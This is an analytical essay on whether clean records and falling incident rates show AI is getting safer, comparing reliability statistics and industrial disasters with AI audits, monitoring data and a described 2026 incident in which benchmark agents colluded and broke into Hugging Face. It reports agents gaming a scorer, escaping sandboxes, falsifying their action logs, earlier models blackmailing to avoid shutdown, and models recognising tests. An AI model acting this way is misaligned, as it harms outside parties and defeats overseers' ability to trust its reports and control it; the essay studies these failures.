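A million tasks may contain far fewer than a million independent trials. Suppose they consist of 1,000 requests, each repeated 1,000 times, and the model either always handles a given request safely or never does. The repetitions add no information, so a clean record limits the failure rate to 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. An attacker makes this worse by searching for the one request that fails.

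Replacing the system causes a bigger problem. In the same mailing-list discussion, another post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that every software update potentially invalidates a car's earlier experience. A new AI model usually differs from its predecessor much more than a car's software changes in a weekly update. If an old model completed 3 million tasks safely, those tasks don't count as evidence that its successor is safe unless we have reason to think the two would fail in similar ways.

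Littlewood and Strigini considered how far a developer's earlier successes could fill this gap. If we start out knowing nothing about a method's success rate, and it has produced n safe products in n attempts, the probability that the next one is safe is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is safe is 11 ÷ 12, so we should still put the chance that it is unsafe at about 8%. Even this estimate assumes the eleventh model is the same kind of product as the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. AI developers release a new model because it can do things the old one could not, and it is least similar to the earlier models in those new abilities.

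New uses have the same effect without any change to the model. A chatbot's record of answering questions about bank accounts is poor evidence of what it will do once it can move money. A system with a long good record can also fail under a condition it has never encountered. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches reportedly met a standard of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

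Faster computers have made some of this testing easier. The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted that engineers could now simulate very long periods of operation, but this leaves doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether it recognises failures. Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was right, though they denied having set any fixed limit on what testing could prove. Where the evidence falls short, they advised withholding the system or openly accepting a less demanding target as a political decision about risk.

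### When a clean record leaves the odds unchanged

A 95% limit does not mean there is a 95% chance the true rate is below it. To get that probability, we also need to state what we believed about the rate before seeing the record, as the Bayesian approach does.

For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple result. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

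t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Growth in use lowers the chance of getting through the next period without a failure. If AI use kept growing at the 4.5-fold yearly pace that Trout and colleagues estimated, a clean year would leave only a 1 ÷ 5.5, or 18%, chance of another. This is too pessimistic for anyone with good independent reasons to expect safety, but their confidence then rests mostly on those reasons and not on the record. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million, someone must have more or less believed beforehand that it would. In slides for a 2025 workshop, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini warns that the expensive analyses behind such beliefs are often wrong.

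With competing hypotheses, we can use Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record under one hypothesis ÷ chance under the other)

One hypothesis is that AI will be safe at every level of capability. A rival hypothesis is that it is safe up to some level that no model has reached and catastrophic above it. Both predict a clean record so far equally well, so that record doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who thought the first hypothesis four times as likely as the second should still think so after a billion tasks without an incident.

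A clean record does count against a third hypothesis, that AI is dangerous already. In this invented example, "dangerous already" means one serious failure per million tasks, and the record is 3 million tasks long:

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of a clean record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at every level | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| Dangerous already | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Dangerous only above a level not yet reached | 20% | 100% | 28% |

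The total probability of danger falls from 50% to 30%, which is reassuring about the models people use today. But the probability that danger lies ahead rises from 20% to 28%, because the probability lost by "dangerous already" is divided between the two remaining hypotheses. Repeating the clean record a thousand times would hardly change these figures. To tell the remaining hypotheses apart, we would need a more capable model or another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how the models work.

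Records are much more informative when the hypotheses predict different results. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles of driverless travel. At the human rate, the robotaxis would have had about 203 crashes. They had about 64, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. There is enough data, though a sceptic can still question whether the comparison is fair.

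AI's record can be informative in this way if dangerous AI would cause smaller failures first. Suppose someone who expected such warnings had put the chance of an incident like July's Hugging Face break-in at 60% if AI is becoming dangerous and 20% if it is not. The break-in should have tripled their odds that AI is becoming dangerous. A year without such an incident would have had a 40% chance if AI is becoming dangerous and an 80% chance if it is not, so it should have halved those odds. Anyone who cites the break-in as evidence for a pause therefore has to accept that a year without one would have been some evidence against a pause.

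### How false alarms should count

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (also on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024) that a run of harmless results does not prove the next step is safe. He was answering critics who sometimes treat years of AI warnings without a catastrophe as a string of failed predictions. In his example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

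The doctor warned only that 100 mg might kill, not that it would. Alexander argues that saying "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction if it doesn't happen now. He applied this to people who worried about AI trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, then 10^25, while critics mocked them each time.

Readers on Astral Codex Ten raised a good objection. The story is convincing because we already know that any drug is toxic at some dose. Whether AI has a fatal dose is in dispute, and each safe step should make us a little less sure that it does. One reader gave the example of being 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. After 990 days without it, you should think it only about as likely as not that it will happen at all.

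The same numbers also support the doctor. The chance that the event will happen the next day rises from about 0.1% at the start to about 5% after 990 quiet days. The event has become less likely overall, but if it is going to happen, it has to happen in the few days left. Similarly, a patient who has survived several doses may have good reason to doubt that the drug is deadly, yet still face a bigger risk from the next dose than from the first.

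How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on how confident the warnings were. Suppose we start out evenly divided between two views: that the forecaster's stated risks are accurate, and that there was never any danger. Ten warnings then turn out to be false alarms:

| Chance of disaster the forecaster gave each time | Chance of ten false alarms if the forecaster was right | Our trust afterwards |
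|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Repeated false alarms should lower trust, as the critics say, but sometimes only very little, as Alexander says. If Christiano's one-year estimate for an AI takeover were exactly 10% and the year passed without one, someone who had given him a 50% chance of being right should lower that only to about 47%. Someone who had been 90% sure that a model larger than GPT-4 would cause a catastrophe would have little credibility left. Many people who issue warnings give no probability, which makes them hard to discredit or to trust.

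It is harder to say how much the steps already passed should reassure us. One reader pointed out that if Fidel Castro had reached 90, nobody would have needed to wonder whether he was immortal, but at 150 they would. We know from tables of human lifespans when to start wondering. We have no such table for AI, and it is not even clear whether to measure the approach to danger in years, computing power or training data. Another reader suggested that each safe step may also help make the next one safer, because defenders learn to handle one generation of AI before the next arrives. That is a reason to move slowly enough for them to learn.

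### Failures that leave no observers

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people looking back will never find one, however dangerous their past was. Philosophers call this effect the anthropic shadow, and they disagree about how much it matters.

In a simple example, a safe world is certain to survive a century and a dangerous one has a 50% chance. People alive at the end had thought the two kinds of world equally likely beforehand. On one view, they should still think so, because they could only have observed a world that survived. A history without extinction is then no evidence of safety.

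On the opposing view, they should count their own survival as evidence. Survival was twice as likely in the safe world, so the odds become two to one in favour of safety. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed his own death. This view seems more convincing when the people asking already existed before the danger, as we did before advanced AI. Even so, survival justifies only an ordinary Bayesian update. That update is small if the catastrophe was unlikely in any one year, and zero if the danger begins at a level of capability that nobody has reached.

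The dispute affects only failures that would leave no one to record them. People survive to record near misses, break-ins and even disasters that kill thousands, so the history of industrial accidents doesn't have this problem.

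## When have falling accident rates misled other industries, and when were they right?

Falling accident rates have misled people most badly when the accidents they counted were not the kind they feared. The rates have been reliable when people counted the harm they feared, had many cases, and could explain the improvement. AI's everyday harms meet some of these conditions, but its possible catastrophes meet almost none.

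### Fewer injuries before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured another 180. In July 2004, the refinery's managers had shown a visiting BP executive a "best ever" recordable injury rate, a standard measure of how often workers need more than first aid. Six days before the explosions, the head of the site told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

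According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that nobody had ever connected to a flare, which would have burned it off safely. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the base of the vent.

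Accidents like this have little in common with the slips, falls and vehicle collisions that make up most of an injury rate. Preventing them is called process safety, and it depends on inspections, working alarms and well-maintained pipes. BP set up a panel under former US secretary of state James Baker to examine how it managed process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Explosions are so rare that they add nothing to the injury rate in a normal year, so the rate mainly reflects how well a company handles minor hazards. BP should have known this, because British safety regulators had criticised its reliance on such figures after three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000.

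Other figures were getting worse. The refinery recorded 399 leaks and other losses of containment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52% in two years. The share of process-safety tasks it completed fell from 95% to 79%. Three workers died there in 2004, yet BP raised the site's bonuses. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, senior executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

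Many warnings never reached the managers. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records for it. In its 2005 safety plan, the refinery acknowledged that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

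A more relevant measure would have helped only if the records behind it were accurate. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state reported no overdue equipment inspections from 2000 to 2004. The Baker panel doubted those figures because its consultants found several pressure vessels and many pipes overdue for inspection.

Inquiries of this kind start from a disaster, so they cannot show that a low injury rate makes an explosion more likely. Many refineries with low rates never explode. But the panel reviewed all five of BP's US refineries and found significant process-safety problems at every one, which suggests that managers could learn little about the risk of explosion from injury rates. Other refiners were proud of their safety records too. Charles Drevna, president of the refiners' trade association, said that refineries protect workers better than almost any other manufacturing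 industry, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*. Jordan Barab, a senior official at the federal workplace safety agency, criticised refiners for giving awards "based solely on a lack of slips, trips and falls". In April 2010 an explosion killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, which had received the association's Gold Award for safety in 2006 and 2007.

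### Shuttle flights that survived a known fault

Unlike the managers at Texas City, NASA's managers watched the right events, but they misread them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded O-rings or leaked past them on some earlier flights. Officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was tolerable.

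The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he argued that the earlier flights showed the opposite. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood, and it could be worse next time. He compared relying on the earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

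Officials had also claimed a "safety factor of three", because gas had eaten only a third of the way through a ring's radius on one earlier flight, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety margin, because its designers expected no cracks. NASA predicted erosion with a curve fitted to past data, but actual erosion was sometimes twice the prediction.

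Feynman found similar reasoning in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. Aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in many of the shuttle's blades, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The same appendix contains a falling rate that was informative. The main engines had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half and only three in the second. Feynman accepted that engineers had probably solved many of the problems, because they had studied each one and tested the repairs. Even so, he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was

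500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was.

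### A good record and a changed aircraft

A falling accident rate can be accurate and well understood but still offer no protection if the product changes. Airline safety had improved for decades, and in 2017 no crash of a commercial passenger jet killed anyone on board. That year airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft with a long record. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

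The industry's accident figures were accurate, but they described aircraft without this software, so a passenger could not tell from them that the new version was different.

### Roads, anaesthetics and robotaxis

In 1966, when Congress passed the first national vehicle-safety laws, about 5.5 Americans died on the roads per 100 million miles driven. By 2013 the rate had fallen 80%, to 1.09. Trout and colleagues found about the same fall in AI incidents relative to use, but over two years instead of 47. A more important difference is that yearly road deaths also fell, from about 51,000 to 33,000, even though Americans were driving more than three times as far, while recorded AI incidents nearly quadrupled.

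The fall in road deaths is credible for several reasons. Deaths are very hard to overlook, and police investigate almost every fatal crash. Tens of thousands of deaths a year are enough to measure a trend. Researchers can also explain much of the fall by seat belts, airbags, stronger car bodies, better roads and less drunk driving, and they can test many of these separately. The average American car is more than 12 years old, so the vehicles on the road change slowly.

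Even this rate has obscured a rise in annual pedestrian deaths, which grew by more than three-quarters between 2009 and 2022 while the overall rate changed much less. The rate can also start rising again, as it did from 2019 to 2021, when it went from about 1.1 to nearly 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles as people drove faster and fewer wore seat belts during the pandemic.

Anaesthesia improved faster, killing about 1 patient in 10,000 in the 1970s and about 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Patients had often died because nobody noticed in time that they were not getting enough oxygen, for example when a breathing tube was in the wrong place. New monitors that tracked oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath let staff see these mistakes within minutes.

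American anaesthetists also studied their failures together, through the Closed Claims Project, in which they collected insurers' files on malpractice cases and looked for patterns. Trout and colleagues credit the project with improving practice and helping to bring about the sharp fall in deaths. Death rates from anaesthesia are less certain than those for roads, because doctors have to judge whether the anaesthetic, the surgery or the illness killed a patient. Training and drugs improved in the same years, so nobody can say precisely how much each change contributed. But deaths fell tenfold, which is too much to be explained by disagreements over borderline cases, and much of the fall has a clear explanation.

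For robotaxis, the useful comparison is with human drivers. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human benchmarks on eleven types of crash, using 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. An earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

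Waymo's own researchers did this work, but other kinds of evidence support it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars from every company that reports to the US regulator with the mix for human drivers. This method doesn't require mileage figures, and its results agree with Waymo's. Insurance claims are another check, because an injured person has good reason to claim even if a company would rather not report the crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures cover only liability claims, so they leave out crashes for which nobody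 tried to hold Waymo responsible.

Accident rates can be compared only if they count the same kinds of events. Abraham and colleagues compare their rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. They warn that the two figures aren't comparable, so the small gap doesn't show that the cars are only slightly safer. Their figure includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

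Deaths are too rare to judge Waymo's death rate from the 56.7 million miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo has since driven several times as far, but in more cities and with newer software. A faulty software update could also reach every car at once, and an average over past miles would not reveal that risk.

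### What made the difference

| Record | Did the events counted share causes with the feared harm? | Did the system stay stable? | Was reporting close to complete? | Did people know why the rate fell or stayed low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries at Texas City | Mostly not | No; equipment was deteriorating | No | Partly, but the reasons had little to do with explosions |
| Shuttle flights | Yes | No; erosion varied from flight to flight | Yes, but officials counted warnings as successes | No |
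| Jet crashes before the 737 MAX | Yes, for older aircraft | No | Yes | Yes, for older aircraft |
| Road deaths | They were the feared harm | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Deaths under anaesthesia | They were the feared harm | Mostly | Less so | Mostly |
| Waymo's injury crashes | They were the feared harm; link to deaths plausible | Partly | Fairly close | Partly |

Of these conditions, the link between the events counted and the feared harm matters most. Without it, better data don't help. BP could have recorded every sprained ankle at Texas City and still learned nothing about the danger from the tower. The link is automatic when the feared harm is common enough to count directly, as it is on the roads. For rare disasters, people have to count something else, and they need a reason to think it has the same causes as the disaster.

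Knowing why an accident rate fell also helps people predict what would make it rise again. An anaesthetist who knows that oxygen monitors save lives can predict that deaths will rise in a hospital without them, but someone who knows only that the rate has fallen cannot. For the same reason, it matters less whether a system stays the same when people understand how it works. The 737 MAX was dangerous because of a particular piece of software, and an engineer who understood that software could have seen the danger before the first crash.

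### How AI compares

| Condition | Everyday harms, such as bad medical advice | Catastrophic harms, such as loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Events counted share causes with the feared harm | Yes, if analysts count that harm directly | Not for most recorded incidents; more plausible for agents that escape restrictions |
| Stable system | No, but common failures can be measured again for each new model | No; the danger may come from new abilities |
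| Complete reporting | No | No |
| Known cause of improvement | In some cases | No measured improvement to explain |

Incident rates can measure everyday AI harms much as accident rates measure harm on the roads. If a chatbot often gives dangerous advice about medicines, a company can count the bad answers directly. Frontier models change far faster than cars do, but people use them so heavily that a company could estimate the rate of a common failure in a new model within days. A fall in that rate would be good evidence about that failure in that model.

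The public figures miss unreported incidents and give too little information about causes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records of AI incidents, as the Closed Claims Project did for anaesthesia. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and set up an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymous reporting might have helped at Texas City, where workers feared punishment.

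The fall in bad responses to ChatGPT users who talked about self-harm is closest in cause to the oxygen monitor case. There was a specific problem, and the responses improved after OpenAI changed its models. The 80% fall in incidents relative to use has no such explanation.

Nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes directly, so any rate offered as reassurance has to count lesser events. Most recorded incidents, such as deepfakes and chatbots inventing refund policies, resemble the minor injuries at Texas City. Companies can reduce them without making it any less likely that a capable agent will escape its developer's control. Incidents in which an agent gets out of a test environment or works around its restrictions are more like leaks of flammable liquid. They usually do little damage, but the same failures in a more capable system could do a great deal.

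The Loss of Control Observatory's count of such reports has been rising. This is weaker evidence of growing danger than the leaks at Texas City were, because people are using many more agents, while a refinery changes little in size over two years.

Even a falling rate of escapes would need an explanation before anyone relied on it. If agents sometimes get around their restrictions and no one is hurt, developers may come to see this as normal, as NASA did with O-ring damage. A harmless outcome matters less than the developers knowing why the agent did it and showing that their fix removed the cause.

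## Do test scores and monitoring show that models are becoming safer?

Incident rates depend on how people use AI and what reaches the press, as well as on the models. Test scores measure the models more directly, because researchers can put two models through the same situations and compare what they do. In these tests, frontier models behaved much better at the end of 2025 than at the start, and at least part of the improvement was real. Then in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders had no reason to expect this from the test scores or from any public count of incidents.

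### The improvement in 2025

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, became worried in 2025 because the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were misbehaving. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o3 lied often, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception. Leike described the problem in an internal memo. By January 2026 he thought the memo no longer held up, and in *Alignment is not solved* he argued that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

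His main evidence came from automated audits, which use three AI models:

1. A researcher gives an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model that is about to be shut down.
2. The auditing model acts out the scenario with the target model and tries to make it misbehave.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

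Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the two models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, and Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equal to Opus 4.5. Results on fixed sets of test questions and users' impressions also suggested that models were improving.

Anthropic can also explain some of the improvement. In earlier tests, most of the models Leike was worried about would blackmail people to avoid being switched off. The company wrote training examples and tasks aimed at such behaviour, and the measured rate fell to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. A similar kind of known cause made the fall in anaesthetic deaths believable.

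Targeted training also makes the score harder to interpret. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, quotes Leike as saying that the audits gave Anthropic "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can try a change and keep it if the score improves. Rinehart thinks this makes alignment something like an ordinary engineering target, and that competition between companies has therefore helped. But selecting changes for a good score, like training a model on one, can produce behaviour that satisfies the judge and leaves other faults in place. A blackmail rate near zero is good evidence about blackmail, but weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to include in the audit.

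Leike himself cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand a model's outputs. Once models do things that people can't follow, improving an audit score would mean trusting a test whose results nobody can check. He calls this problem unsolved, and he plans to build an AI researcher that is about as good as a human one and trustworthy enough to work on the problem.

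Other researchers became more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even the lower figure would be a very large risk by ordinary standards. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, helps explain some of the disagreement. We would expect today's models to behave well if alignment is fairly easy, but also if it is as hard as the Apollo programme and the hard part has not begun, so the scores do little to rule out the second possibility.

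Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, was more guarded in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement was too slow for the growing stakes. Models still cheated on tasks and were sometimes dishonest, and attackers could still manipulate them.

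Barak was most encouraged that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion. Developers could therefore use models to monitor other models instead of relying on people to read everything. He warned that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already have a good deal of situational awareness. He thought the best argument for a pause was that society is unprepared, but he considered a pause impractical and doubted that governments would use the time well.

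### Tens of millions of coding sessions

Audits put models in invented situations, but in March 2026 OpenAI published figures from real work, covering tens of millions of coding sessions by AI agents inside the company. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session afterwards, with access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered an alert at the highest level.

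If there were 20 million sessions, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. Some of the alerts were for agents that had tried to get round restrictions or upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming, or a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

These figures are better than any public incident rate in two respects. OpenAI knew the number of sessions and the number of alerts, so nobody had to estimate exposure. The agents were also doing ordinary work, which is less likely to look like a test.

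The figures are less reassuring if the monitor misses a lot of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees complained about, as well as other cases, but it could do that and still miss misbehaviour that employees never noticed. Another concern is that a model may be poor at monitoring closely related models. OpenAI's staff replied that they also use older models as monitors, and that the misbehaviour they saw was mostly an obsession with finishing the task. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, but that could still be thousands of sessions.

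The largest gap in the figures was that they covered only agents that helped staff write code, while the July attack came from agents taking a test.

### 1,200 agents and a message board

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each of which was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Agents that got stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

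Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents found a way to leave each other messages through shared software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

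About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, apparently because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part. In March, Barak had been glad not to see this kind of behaviour.

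The evidence does not suggest that the agents wanted power or were plotting against people. When agents discussed hiding what they had done, the investigators found in every case that they were trying to fool the scorer rather than a human. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, which would worry anyone who relies on such records. The cases found were all small experiments and easy to spot, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

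About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest of the agents in the test were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available to customers, running with reduced safeguards for the test.

The investigators had unusually good but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI and read or searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems and how the behaviour had arisen. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted keeping in mind that they might discourage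 companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stood by their conclusions.

The biggest difficulty for Wijk and colleagues was the amount of text, which forced them to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that a careful person would not have made, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. A commenter on Leike's essay had similarly argued that human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, while closely related models may make the same ones.

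### Why no public count gave a warning

OpenAI's report shows that agents had been misbehaving in similar ways for two months:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another in shared software |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices some of this, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to agents on the ExploitGym test; staff on call advise that it need not stop |
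| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared software, and switch it off |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask about its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may have been responsible |
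| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

A database built from news stories would have recorded no incidents before 16 July, because journalists had nothing to report until then. A perfect measure of customers' use would not have helped either, because no customer was involved. OpenAI had several of the facts but did not put them together in time. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, or how significant it was. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

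METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* was a more useful source, because it covers only agents that knowingly acted against their users' wishes. It had 44 entries before the attack. Of these, 25 involved both some deception and going beyond the task, and five involved steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

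METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks) accounted for 21 of the 24, so comparing companies by this list would mostly show how much they disclose. METR could not rule out much more serious incidents that a company had kept quiet or failed to notice, and by the end of June there was one at OpenAI.

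When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found another trend that an overall rate would have hidden. In one training run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly as common throughout, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing also increased during training. Some of this behaviour earned high scores, which would have taught the model to do it more.

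On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described a different failure of testing. During limited internal use, a model built to work for very long periods had done things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post a result publicly, where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and let some staff use the model again. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since.

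The clean record may well have been accurate for the use it described, but it came from one closely watched part of the company and was published a week after hundreds of agents elsewhere in the company had broken into another firm.

### The crash-test analogy

In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, the commentator Richard Hanania (2026) argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from such incidents, because most of the alarming ones happened in tests with the safeguards turned off. He compares this to testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. Many crash-test dummies would be destroyed, and people would wrongly conclude that cars are inherently unsafe.

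For customers' use of AI, he has a good point. OpenAI turned off its cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, it found that its production instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. A reviewing model it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran these checks itself, afterwards, and called some of them preliminary. But Wijk and colleagues also thought the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it was not their job to check.

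The hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 attackers to about seven. Seven agents might not have managed the attack, since much of the progress depended on large numbers working together. But companies run many more than 700 agents, so some would still behave this way even if the behavior became a hundred times rarer.

The crash-test analogy is weaker for the risks of developing AI. A crash test harms only dummies, but this test affected Hugging Face, a real company that hadn't agreed to take part. The test also had one safeguard that was supposed to be working, isolation from the internet, and the agents broke through it. Finally, manufacturers normally drive cars without seatbelts only in crash tests. OpenAI says that research workloads, including training, often run without the safeguards that protect customers, so those safeguards are often missing during ordinary internal work as well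 as during tests.

Unlike a car, an AI model might try to get around its safeguards. A safeguard that works on a model that doesn't try may work less well on one that does, so developers can't simply multiply the chance that the model misbehaves by the chance that the safeguard fails, as if the two were independent.

Hanania adds that dangerous technologies usually reveal their dangers quickly. Cars, aircraft and railways killed people as soon as they came into use. A lack of early harm from AI would count against the view that today's models are already very dangerous, but it would be weak evidence about more capable ones. One could also reasonably count the July attack as an early sign of danger.

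### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test and worse when it does not will get a flattering score:

measured rate = (share of tests recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

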